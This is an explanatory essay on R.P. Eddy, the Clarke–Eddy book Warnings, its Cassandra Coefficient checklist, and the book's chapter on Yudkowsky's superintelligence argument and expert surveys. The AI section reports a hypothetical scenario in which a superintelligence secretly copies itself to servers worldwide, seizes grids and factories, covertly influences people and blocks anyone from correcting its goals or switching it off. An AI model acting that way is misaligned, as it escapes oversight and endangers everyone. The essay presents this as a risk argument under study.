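# R.P. Eddy on ignored experts and warnings of AI catastrophe

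## Eddy's career and the study of ignored experts

R.P. Eddy is a former US diplomat and White House counterterrorism official who now runs Ergo, a private intelligence firm. With Richard A. Clarke, long one of Washington's most senior counterterrorism officials, he wrote *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), a book about experts who foresaw disasters but could not get anyone to act. Its second half covers warnings that have not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, could end humanity. In 2025 Eddy endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that case at length.

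Eddy has a degree in neuroscience and has spent his career on terrorism, diplomacy and intelligence, not AI research. He brings to the argument about AI his experience of how governments decide which threats to believe, and a published method for making that decision. Readers can therefore check his later statements on AI against a standard he helped write eight years earlier, which most endorsements don't allow. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Soares now leads. A post on its site, *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, records surprise at how warmly national security professionals received the book. Eddy appears there beside a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center and a White House arms control official from the Obama years.

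### From the White House to Ergo

The best official account of Eddy's career is Representative Jane Harman's introduction of him as a witness before her subcommittee on May 15, 2008, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Resilient Homeland* (2008). Harman said he had been director for counterterrorism at the White House National Security Council, the staff that advises the president on foreign and military affairs. He had also been chief of staff to US ambassador to the United Nations Richard Holbrooke, senior adviser on intelligence and counterterrorism to the Secretary of Energy, and senior policy officer to the UN Secretary-General. He had represented the United States in international negotiations, including those that created the International Criminal Court.

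*R.P. Eddy*, Ergo's biography of its chief executive, gives the other names as Bill Richardson at the Department of Energy and Kofi Annan at the UN. It credits Eddy as an architect of the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria while at the UN. MIRI places the White House job in Bill Clinton's presidency but overstates it by calling Eddy "Director of" the council. A director at the council is a staff member with a portfolio and ranks below the senior directors.

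After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York Police Department asked Eddy and the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, to build it a small research group on terrorism. This became the Center for Policing Terrorism, which private donors funded and Eddy still directed in 2008. *Testimony of R.P. Eddy before The House Committee on Homeland Security* (Eddy, 2008), his statement to the subcommittee, is the earliest substantial text setting out his own view of warning. He argued that Washington had spent heavily on federal agencies and overseas intelligence and had treated local police as a clean-up crew. Yet local officers had stopped two of the 9/11 hijackers for traffic offenses and let them go. The country had 730,000 local police and perhaps 2,500 FBI agents on domestic counterterrorism, so the first sign of a plot would most likely reach someone far from the capital who had not been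 trained to recognize it.

The hearing was about resilience, the ability to recover after an attack, and Eddy told the members that recovery has limits. He said that some attacks he judged highly likely in the medium term were "so horrific that the only real strategic alternative is prevention." His testimony came nine years before *Warnings* and concerned only terrorism.

### Clarke, and how the question arose

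Clarke had advised Ronald Reagan, Clinton and both Presidents Bush, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *An evening with Richard Clarke* (2018). Before 9/11 he was one of the officials most worried about al-Qaeda, and in his 2004 memoir, *Against All Enemies*, he attacked several administrations for being lax about terrorism.

Clarke and Eddy say in the opening chapter of *Warnings* that it is not a sequel to that memoir, but they include a few paragraphs by Clarke alone about the September 11 attacks because everyone asks. Clarke does not claim to have predicted the attacks, and he names others who were raising the alarm, including the CIA's director, George Tenet, and the FBI agent John O'Neill. They had what military intelligence calls strategic warning, knowledge that an enemy intends to strike, but lacked tactical warning, knowledge of the time, place and method. Clarke blames this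 on senior CIA staff who, he says, kept the hijackers' presence in the country from the FBI and the White House, a charge he admits is controversial. He says officials in the incoming Bush administration heard the warnings but did not fully believe them and did not act. Most had been out of government for eight years, and nothing like the attacks had ever happened. Clarke is judging people who set his advice aside, so his account deserves some caution, but it previews most of the book's later argument.

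The two men give a more ordinary account of the book's origin. They had known each other for over twenty years, had worked together on al-Qaeda, Ebola and several wars, and often discussed over whisky how some recent disaster might have gone better. Almost every disaster had led to an investigation, and many of the investigations revealed that an expert had predicted what would happen. They began to wonder whether these experts, and the people who ignored them, had something in common that one could spot in time.

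They named these ignored experts after Cassandra, a princess of Troy in Greek myth. Apollo gave her the power to foresee disasters and cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She foretold the burning of her city, the Trojans mocked her, and she became one of the victims of its fall.

Clarke and Eddy use the name "Cassandra" for a credible expert who warns accurately of a disaster and is not heeded. This follows the myth, in which Cassandra was right, rather than everyday English, in which a Cassandra is a person who worries too much. In a video for Big Think, Clarke excludes people with premonitions and people who constantly predict doom and are occasionally right. A Cassandra can be famous, and the example that friends suggested most often was Winston Churchill in the 1930s. Because the definition requires accuracy, a person who warns of a future disaster is at most a possible Cassandra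 until it happens.

The book's first half goes through seven past disasters:

- Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990
- Hurricane Katrina in Louisiana in 2005
- the tsunami and reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011
- repeated mining disasters in West Virginia
- the rise of ISIS, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq
- Bernie Madoff's investment fraud
- the financial crisis and recession of 2008

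Clarke and Eddy drew on these cases to make a checklist of 24 factors for judging new warnings, and a sequence of three steps in which people must hear a forecast, then believe it, then act on it. All seven cases were included in the book because the disaster happened and the expert was right. They therefore show what being ignored looks like, but not how many equally qualified people gave equally firm warnings of things that never came. A reader named Ralph Gonzalez made this point in a comment under *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette. He wrote that anyone who forecast a severe slump for every major city on earth would be right about a few of them, and would still deserve no attention.

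### Ivor van Heerden and the New Orleans levees

Ivor van Heerden, a South African with a doctorate from Louisiana State University (LSU), became deputy director of its Hurricane Center in 1998. There he began to model storm surge, the rise of seawater that a hurricane drives ashore, for greater New Orleans. A surge model computes how high the water will stand along the coast in a storm of a given strength and track, and the result can be compared with the height of the levees. By Clarke's account in The Pennsylvania Gazette, van Heerden concluded that the levee system was nowhere near adequate for a hurricane as powerful as Katrina turned out to be. In the terms Clarke uses for al-Qaeda, this was strategic warning. No model could predict the date of such a hurricane, but the date hardly mattered in deciding whether to raise the levees.

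Officials had heard the warning that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. In July 2004, thirteen months before Katrina, federal, state and local emergency planners rehearsed such a flood in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, for which LSU supplied surge modeling. So they failed either to believe the forecast or to act on it.

Clarke's explanation, reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, is what the book calls initial occurrence syndrome, the habit of dismissing an event because nothing like it has happened before. The people involved could not remember New Orleans ever flooding on that scale. Cost probably mattered at least as much. Better levees take years and a lot of public money, and Clarke and Eddy write that when a warning would be expensive to act on, the chance of action often falls close to zero.

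Clarke was wrong about one detail when he told Big Think that the New Orleans Cassandra "was fired for making a prediction that the city would flood." Van Heerden did lose his position at LSU, but the university made that decision in 2009, well after the flood, when he had become a prominent public critic of the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees. This may reflect worse on LSU than Clarke's version does, but it isn't evidence of how officials treated the forecast.

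### Robert Ford and the rise of ISIS

Unlike van Heerden, an academic outside the chain of command, Robert Ford was the US ambassador to Syria. Ford, a career diplomat and fluent Arabic speaker, told senators in *US Strategy To Defeat ISIS* (Ford, 2014) that he had spent almost five years in Baghdad, first as senior political adviser and later as deputy to a series of ambassadors. He reached Damascus in January 2011, as the Arab Spring uprisings were spreading. The State Department briefly pulled him out that October because of threats to his safety, and the embassy closed the following February. According to VICE News, Ford then dealt with the Syrian opposition from Washington until he retired in 2014.

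In Clarke's account for Big Think, Ford predicted that a new terrorist organization would fill the power vacuum if the United States did not help the opposition to President Bashar al-Assad. The group would also grow in Iraq, where a Shia-led government was alienating the Sunni minority, and terrorists would for the first time hold a territory larger than many countries, with cities of over a million people. Ford urged President Obama to act first by giving the rebels serious training and equipment. Officials in Washington thought he was exaggerating, Clarke says, because no terrorist group had ever run a state. They also checked with Israel, Jordan, Britain and Germany, whose experts did not foresee this either.

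Ford's own statements differ a little from Clarke's account. The Libertarian Institute's *How Ambassador Robert Ford Attempted to Whitewash the CIA’s Dirty War*, a hostile essay, quotes his recollection of a warning he gave the National Security Council in July 2012. He said that the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian wing, would eventually capture the east of the country unless the United States helped to arm moderate commanders. ISIS, which became Nusra's rival, took the east instead. Ford named the wrong group but was right about the place and the mechanism, which is still very good for a forecast made two years ahead. Speaking to PBS in 2014 about the ungoverned spaces in which such groups set up, he said, "We warned about this years ago on the Syria team at the State Department." He seems from this to have been the head of an office whose view did not prevail, rather than the lone outlier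 Clarke describes.

The reasons it did not prevail are also open to dispute. In WBEZ's *Former Ambassador Says Obama ‘Overlearned’ Iraq* (2016), Dennis Ross, a former adviser to Obama, gives almost the opposite explanation to Clarke's. "Every time he looked at Syria, he saw Iraq," Ross says of the president. On this account, Obama held back because a disastrous American war had already happened next door and he feared a repeat. In an interview that WRVO carried (2014), Obama said that only a political accommodation among Syria's factions could settle the conflict. The correspondent Deborah Amos pointed out in the same broadcast that Ford also wanted a political settlement, but he believed that Assad would never negotiate without military pressure from the rebels.

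About a year after leaving government, Ford stopped calling for weapons for the rebels, whom he now described as disjointed and untrustworthy because they worked with jihadists, according to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights' *In dramatic shift, former U.S. envoy no longer supports arming Syria rebels*. This doesn't prove that arming them in 2012 would have failed, since the rebels of 2015 had been through three more years of war. But it does show that the forecast and the remedy are separate questions, which the book's three steps combine. A president could have believed Ford's entire forecast and still had grounds to doubt that shipping arms would prevent what he predicted.

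### Who is speaking, and for whom

*Warnings* uses "we" nearly throughout, and the accounts of van Heerden and Ford above come largely from Clarke, writing or talking alone. Eddy speaks for himself in only a few sources. Apart from the 2008 testimony, these are mostly interviews from the summer the book came out, with the podcaster James Altucher in *Secrets in Life*, on the Smart People Podcast, and for the investors' channel Real Vision (2017). He also spoke to a writer for Big Think during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he called "the most foreseeable catastrophe I can think of."

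In these interviews, Eddy puts more emphasis on listeners' biases than Clarke does. Clarke tends to talk about precedent and about organizations in which nobody is responsible for the problem. When Altucher asked why people ignore good warnings, Eddy answered that "it comes down to our human biases." He said listeners discount an expert who is abrasive, whose data they cannot follow, or whose politics they dislike. His example was Harry Markopolos, the investigator who brought the regulator hard evidence against Madoff but whom its staff found obnoxious. Eddy also insisted that everyone in the book who was right was a proven technical expert on the subject of the warning.

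Eddy also sells advice through Ergo, whose clients are governments and large institutions. According to his author biography from Porchlight Books, he advises intelligence agencies, corporations and investors. The advisers listed in Ergo's *Leadership* include a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service and a former White House national security adviser. Clarke runs a security consultancy, Good Harbor. This work gives both men long practice in telling good information from bad. It also gives them a commercial reason to believe that disasters are foreseeable and that clients can escape them by listening to the right experts, though no obvious reason to favor one warning over another.

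The marketing sometimes claimed more than the book did. Clarke and Eddy wrote that in "many instances" an expert had seen the disaster coming. By July 2017, Real Vision was telling its subscribers that every major global catastrophe had been predictable, and that the person who warned of it had been ignored each time.

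## How the Cassandra Coefficient judges a warning

Clarke and Eddy call their 24-factor checklist the Cassandra Coefficient. In their opening chapter, they describe it as a score for how likely a person's warning is to be accurate and to be ignored. These are separate questions, because people can act promptly on a sound warning and can also ignore a crank's.

Harvey Freedenberg, reviewing the book for Shelf Awareness, understood the score as a measure of the risk that decision-makers will ignore a warning. Clarke claims more in a Big Think video, where he says the template can begin to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little." Most of the factors concern whether a warning will be ignored, and only a handful, such as whether the person giving it is a proven expert with data, have much to do with whether it is true.

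### The 24 factors

Clarke and Eddy sort the factors into four groups: the warning, the decision-makers who would have to respond, the possible Cassandra, and the critics who reject the warning.

| Group | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability | Somebody could do something to prevent or reduce the harm |
| | Initial occurrence syndrome | Nothing like it has happened before, so people dismiss it |
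| | Erroneous consensus | Most experts wrongly agree that there is no danger |
| | Magnitude overload | The disaster is too large for people to take in |
| | Outlandishness | The prediction sounds absurd or like science fiction |
| | Invisible obvious | The danger is in plain sight and people overlook it |
| The decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody clearly has the job of responding |
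| | Agenda inertia | Leaders are busy with the plans they already had |
| | Complexity mismatch | Leaders lack the training to follow the evidence |
| | Ideological response rejection | The remedy offends the leaders' politics |
| | Profiles in cowardice | Leaders see the need to act but lack the courage |
| | Satisficing | Leaders settle for a partial measure that is too small |
| | Inability to discern the unusual | Leaders miss signs that something is out of the ordinary |
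| The possible Cassandra | Proven technical expert | The person has a strong record in the relevant field |
| | Off-putting personality | The person annoys or alienates listeners |
| | Data driven | The warning comes from evidence, not from a hunch |
| | Orthogonal thinker | The person approaches the problem from an unusual angle |
| | Questioner | The person doubts what others accept |
| | Sense of personal responsibility | The person feels a duty to make others listen |
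| | High anxiety | The person worries more than most people do |
| The critics | Scientific reticence | Critics want more proof than anyone can get in time |
| | Personal or professional investment | Critics have money, status or a career at stake |
| | Non-expert rejection | People without the relevant expertise dismiss the warning |
| | "Now is not the time" fallacy | Critics accept the problem but want to deal with it later |

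A user of the checklist considers the factors in each of the four groups and then rates the whole group high, medium, low or absent. Clarke and Eddy stress that the ratings come from an analyst's judgment, and they offer no formula. They don't weight the groups or add the ratings into a total.

In the Big Think video, Clarke calls the person giving the warning the most important determinant. He says Cassandras have an international reputation in their field, have usually never predicted a disaster before, and often run the program that collects the data. They become more strident when nobody listens, which is partly why others find them off-putting. Clarke links their anxiety to what an Israeli psychiatrist calls sentinel intelligence. He compares it to being the first person in a theater to smell smoke and pulling the fire alarm instead of just remarking on the smell.

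Clarke judges the critics mainly by whether they dispute the data. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that Cassandras challenge other experts to prove them wrong and that the experts never can. His example in the video is the climate scientist James Hansen, who predicts a much faster rise in sea level than the UN's climate panel does. Clarke says other experts had plenty of criticisms of Hansen, such as that he made leaps of faith, but none said his data was wrong. Hansen replied that to satisfy them he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly.

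This is a weaker test than Clarke suggests. Experts often accept the same data but disagree about what it implies for the future, so a forecast can be badly wrong even when its data are sound. "Leaps of faith" may have been a fair description of the step from an ancient warm period to the next fifty years. The factor's name, "scientific reticence", is also ambiguous. Clarke applies it to critics who wait too long for proof, while Larry Garber, who reviewed the book for the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, applies it to a predictor who rushes out a warning before the data are complete. Two analysts who read the term differently could easily score the same warning in opposite directions.

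Some factors, such as an erroneous consensus, also require the user to decide first whether the lone expert is right, which is what the user is trying to find out. Outlandish claims and off-putting personalities are at least as common among cranks as among Cassandras, so while they help explain why people ignored a good warning, they don't help anyone identify one.

### The Madoff warning

Bernie Madoff's fraud is a good test of the checklist because it left a long paper trail. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones and inventing the profits. He told clients that he bought shares in large companies, sold options that capped his gains and bought other options that limited his losses. Such a portfolio still rises and falls with the market between those limits, so it has to have some losing months, but Madoff reported hardly any.

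Harry Markopolos, who managed options portfolios for a Boston firm, concluded that nobody could earn returns as steady as Madoff's from Madoff's strategy, as WBUR's *Madoff tipster Harry Markopolos assails SEC* (2009) reported from his testimony to Congress. He also found that the strategy would have required more options than the market contained. The figures looked wrong to him within five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. The Washington Times (2009) reports that he needed four hours to work out the fraud.

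In 2000 Markopolos submitted his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, through Ed Manion, a former trader who worked in its Boston office. In testimony reprinted in Brokers Advocate's *Madoff whistleblower's inside the SEC story* (2009), he called Manion the only person there with the right background to understand it. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he blamed "over-lawyering" at the agency for much of what followed. Madoff was also a formidable target, as a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange who sat on SEC advisory committees. Markopolos told Congress that the SEC could have shut the fund down while it held less than $7 billion. When it collapsed in December 2008, investigators suspected a $50 billion fraud.

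The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, largely agreed with him, finding that the agency had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009). Kotz counted six complaints between 1992 and 2008, including one that Markopolos submitted in 2005, according to JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009). Clarke says in the Big Think video that Markopolos went to the SEC six times, which probably credits him with other people's complaints. The SEC looks worse for having heard from several sources rather than one.

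Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, applied the Coefficient to this warning in a January 2018 review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He judged that 10 of the 24 factors supported the warning. His judgments are listed below, sorted into the book's groups.

| Group | Factors supporting the warning | McCluskey's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | 1 of 6 | Low |
| The decision-makers | 3 of 7 | Moderate |
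| The possible Cassandra | 5 of 7 | High |
| The critics | 1 of 4 | Low |

McCluskey concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority," even though Clarke and Eddy derived their checklist partly from the Madoff case.

The warning itself got a low rating because the Coefficient counts obstacles to belief in a warning's favor, and two of them were missing. Ponzi schemes are a familiar crime, so initial occurrence syndrome didn't apply. Many people in finance already distrusted Madoff, so there was no mistaken consensus in his favor. Both facts made Markopolos easier to believe, so his true warning got a lower score for being plausible.

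McCluskey expects that Clarke and Eddy would dispute his scoring, and he was himself unsure about complexity mismatch. The SEC's lawyers may not have followed the mathematics, but they could have caught Madoff by listening to the experts who doubted him and making the simple checks that Kotz says they never made. Clarke and Eddy could also accept all four ratings and still reject the conclusion. If the person giving the warning matters most, as Clarke says, then a high rating for Markopolos should outweigh two low ones. The book has no rule that settles how to combine the groups.

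### How many false alarms get through

Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from the book's seven past cases, all of them true warnings, so testing it on those cases overstates how often it recognizes a true warning and can't show how often it approves a false one. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, measures the quality of a warning signal by its rates of both false positives and false negatives.

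A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings of disaster, and 10 of them are true. A test flags 8 of the 10 true warnings, but it also flags 99 of the 990 false ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False warnings | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All warnings | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged warnings are true, or about 7.5%. That is much better than choosing at random, which would find a true warning 1% of the time. If the test flagged only 1% of the false warnings, it would flag about 18 warnings in total, and nearly half would be true. To find the Coefficient's real rate, someone would have to score a large batch of old warnings without knowing how each one turned out.

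McCluskey sees many false alarms in his line of work. One of the book's Cassandras foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey writes that thousands of similarly competent people are trying to attract attention by warning about some company, and that he ignores most of them because their good warnings look too much like their bad ones. He began to apply the checklist to several other warnings, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, the underdiagnosis of thyroid disease and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. Each time, he was heading for a "maybe". His complaint about the checklist seems too harsh for the joke, which has no proven expert behind it, but it is fair for the others.

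Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that people sometimes heed warnings that turn out to be false. The book deals briefly with two well-known examples. One was the Y2K warning that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong, so it is hard to tell how far the warning was a false alarm and how far it prevented failures.

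The other example, the "population bomb," is clearer. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but famine on that scale never came. Ehrlich would do fairly well on much of the checklist. He argued from data, questioned accepted ideas, felt a duty to speak out and described an enormous disaster. A strict scorer might mark him down because he specialized in butterflies, but a busy official could easily have overlooked that. McCluskey doubts that the book's advice would do much to prevent similar mistakes.

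According to the Fukushima chapter, many people had warned that Japan's defenses took no account of a giant tsunami in the year 869. At one nuclear site somebody listened, and the plant got adequate protection. Comparing that warning with the ones that failed might show which factors decide whether people act, but the only difference McCluskey could find was that the successful Cassandra seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. He complains that the book praises data-driven experts but relies mostly on anecdotes, and he recommends Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored large numbers of forecasts whether or not they came true.

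The book's Cassandras may also have been less neglected than the name implies. The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books, who gave *Warnings* five stars, called them "anything but ignored," although some had struggled for decades to get a hearing. Hansen testified before Congress in 1988. Clarke and Eddy can answer that people must also believe a forecast and act on it. But they write in the opening chapter that the hard part may be realizing that "these invisible people exist," which is a poor description of Hansen, a famous NASA scientist.

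### What to do with a warning that passes

Clarke and Eddy have a good reply to much of this criticism. They offer the Coefficient as a way to decide which warnings "deserve a closer listen," and they decline to endorse the present-day predictions they apply it to. If a high score means only that a warning should be seriously examined, a success rate of 7.5% is quite acceptable. Clarke told *Harvard Business Review*, in remarks that IBM quotes on its security blog, that the decision-maker should then test the claim and send it for peer review. If nobody can disprove it, he said, "you've got to keep an eye on it."

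A cheap precaution can also be worth buying when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a warning has a 7.5% chance of being true, and a precaution would save $1 billion if the disaster happened. The precaution is worth $75 million on average, so a government should pay $10 million for it but not $200 million, at least until it has better evidence. This reasoning supports a lot of preparation, but not drastic action based on a checklist.

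The advice in *Warnings* that leaders watch their own reactions is similarly well supported. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public and institutions assess risk, recommends listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are." It also treats disrespect for a messenger as a danger sign when the message is unwelcome. An official can follow that advice without believing that an annoying expert is more likely to be right.

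Clarke and Eddy describe four responses to a warning. Surveillance means watching for signs that the disaster is approaching. Hedging means making modest preparations in case the warning proves true. Mitigation limits the damage, and prevention stops the disaster from happening.

Clarke and Eddy also warn leaders against satisficing, by which they mean ordering further study or taking another step far too small for the threat. This advice is hard to reconcile with their support for surveillance. A government that pays for a monitoring program could be following their recommendation or satisficing, depending on whether officials have decided which findings would call for stronger action and whether they would then take it.

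Somebody also has to find the warnings and examine them. Clarke argues in The Pennsylvania Gazette that senior officials have too little time to look for more problems, and that departments usually set up an office for a problem only after someone else discovers it. One exception is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose "disease detectives" look for new outbreaks. Clarke and Eddy therefore proposed a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. It would have a deliberately vague mandate to search across departments for impending disasters that no part of government was handling, and would leave continuing problems such as obesity to others. It would also encourage agencies to tolerate dissent from qualified experts, and train a small group from every cabinet agency to recognize good warnings.

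Garber doubts that discovery is the main problem. When he wrote in 2017, agencies such as NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already had experts working on the threats in the book but lacked money. An office that found more threats would not decide how much to spend on asteroids and how much on extreme poverty, or whether to put a future pandemic ahead of Russia and China. Garber was surprised that two former National Security Council officials gave no guidance on such choices. He also wanted more about international rules, and found their faith in human Cassandras a little "quaint" when machines increasingly detect failing infrastructure and health emergencies. His point about money is the most damaging to the proposal, because New Orleans had a forecast and a rehearsal of the flood but still didn't have the levees it needed.

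McCluskey thought a National Warning Office was cheap enough to be worth trying, though he saw little reason to expect much from it. The proposal did not lead to one. Congress took a step in that direction in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers such as pandemics, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies. The law covers threats Congress already knew about, whereas Clarke and Eddy wanted a permanent staff to look for threats everybody had missed.

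Clarke and Eddy also proposed a Cassandra Award to honor people who give such warnings. The prize might compensate them a little, since Clarke says some have lost their jobs or been ordered to keep quiet. If the judges waited for the disaster, though, they would reward lucky guesses along with good forecasts. To give the award earlier, they would need a test that could tell the two apart.

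## The 2017 chapter on Yudkowsky and superintelligence

In the second half of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy apply their checklist to seven dangers that had not yet struck: AI, pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, the Internet of Things, asteroid impacts and gene editing. They interviewed Yudkowsky, their possible Cassandra for AI. When the book came out, Clarke and Eddy also set out his argument in a guest commentary for GeekWire, a technology news site. Because they wrote it together, it doesn't show what Eddy alone thought about AI in 2017.

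### From narrow AI to extinction

Clarke and Eddy start with the AI of the time, which stacked boxes, traded stocks and answered voice commands. They call it weak or narrow AI and describe it as software that picks from preprogrammed responses. Machine learning goes further because the program improves at a set goal without a person writing every rule. They argue that computers that teach themselves will compound their gains until they are smarter than their makers. A superintelligent computer would then rewrite its own source code, build itself new robotic tools and keep improving. Clarke and Eddy leave open whether this would happen gradually or within a second of someone turning the machine on.

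The chapter moves too quickly from machine learning to self-improvement. A typical machine-learning program in 2017 adjusted numbers inside a design that people had chosen, and it could not invent a better design. Self-improvement is a stronger idea, which comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts his 1965 proposal that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter. The smarter machines would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

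Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself. If the first round of redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. If each round instead adds 10% more than the last, ability grows without limit, and if the rounds are also short, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky wrote four years before *Warnings* that researchers had made very little attempt to formalize Good's thesis.

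Clarke and Eddy then explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. Humans dominate the planet because they are the smartest animals, not the fastest or strongest. Once something else is smarter, people survive only if it lets them. It could kill people without hating them. "You are made out of atoms which it can use for something else," Yudkowsky says. Nearly any large goal takes materials and energy, which people also need, and people might try to switch the machine off.

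In the scenario Clarke and Eddy describe, the AI first secretly copies itself to servers around the world, so that destroying one copy would not stop it. It seizes power grids, telecommunications and factories through the internet, builds its own machines and influences people's decisions without their knowledge. They quote the AI programmer Keefe Roedersheimer, who told NPR in 2011 that this would be much worse than the *Terminator* films. His version has no human resistance like the one in the films, because everybody is dead.

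Clarke and Eddy name Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk to show that others share Yudkowsky's concern. They wrongly call Hawking a Nobel laureate. None of the four was an AI researcher, which is odd because Clarke and Eddy insist elsewhere on proven technical experts.

### Friendly AI and the case against waiting

Yudkowsky's answer in 2017 was friendly AI, his term for an AI built from the start to have goals that are good for people. His call for a halt to development came later. Clarke and Eddy report his view that safeguards have to be in place before an AI can broadly reprogram itself. After that, an AI with the wrong goals could prevent anyone from correcting them.

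They misdescribe part of the proposal. In the book and again in the commentary, they write that Yudkowsky envisions "a system of checks and balances" to keep the AI's growth auditable and controllable. In his review on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey suspected that they had imported the idea from politics without enough thought. Checks and balances work among rivals of roughly equal strength, but in Yudkowsky's scenario a single AI becomes far more capable than everyone else. McCluskey compared the plan to mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among them. He knew of one book, *Beyond AI*, that proposes something similar, but its argument depends on rejecting Yudkowsky's claim that one AI could take over the world.

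In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was concerned with the AI's own goals and with designing a mind that would act benevolently. A regulator can audit a system and restrain it from outside, but in Yudkowsky's view outside restraint fails once the system is smart enough, so somebody must first solve the scientific problem of how to give it the right goals. McCluskey still thought that Clarke and Eddy had represented Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, and better than most laymen do.

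Nobody knew how long there was to solve that problem. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence "could be five years out; it could be forty years out," or sixty, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to do anything. He said that when an AI begins to look as though it might be smarter than you, far smarter ones are not very far away. He compared the present to the hour before a final exam, when everyone is trying to study as much as possible.

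Clarke and Eddy add that no international organization could track all the efforts to build superintelligence, some of them covert, much less predict which would succeed or when. They call "wait and see" a form of satisficing and write that Yudkowsky and his supporters consider it a "Kevorkian prescription," after Jack Kevorkian, the doctor who helped patients kill themselves.

That October, Yudkowsky developed the point in an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In the passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he predicts that people who decline to act under uncertainty will at best act too late to help much, and in the average case will not act until it is "essentially over."

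This is a good argument for starting early. If the safety research needs fifteen years and superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving sooner, a government that waits for a clear sign accepts at least a one-in-five chance of being unprepared. Research costs little by comparison. In Clarke's terms, this is strategic warning without tactical warning, as with the New Orleans levees.

The chapter's argument is much weaker as a case for despair. Clarke and Eddy report that Yudkowsky is "pretty sure he will fail" and thinks humanity is probably doomed. But if superintelligence might be sixty years away, that conclusion also requires a reason to think that sixty years of work would not be enough, or that people would waste the time. Clarke and Eddy give little reason to believe either.

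Clarke and Eddy ask outright whether Yudkowsky is a modern-day Cassandra and leave the question open. But they place the question directly after the story of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned about the rubber seals that failed in 1986, killing seven astronauts. The comparison makes Yudkowsky's evidence look stronger than it was, because the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while nobody had examined a superintelligence.

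### What AI researchers thought

Clarke and Eddy wrote in the book that nearly every expert in the field expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and most by 2040. McCluskey replied that fewer than half expected one at all. He guessed that Clarke and Eddy had confused it with human-level AI, but even that had more doubters than they claimed.

The surveys of the time support him. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable, polled the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered thought the chance of human-level AI would not reach 50% for over 25 years. The date of 2040 probably comes from Bostrom's pooled results for several groups, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that human-level AI, an earlier milestone than superintelligence, would arrive by then. In 2016, Katja Grace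 and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. About half called it unlikely to be right, and fewer than a third called it likely.

Some of the most prominent critics in 2017 were AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had attacked Bostrom in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. He asked fellows of the field's main professional society when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never." Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He also wrote that pessimists tend to overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

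In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger can still be serious, as with climate change. They compared the point about benefits to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might be cheap.

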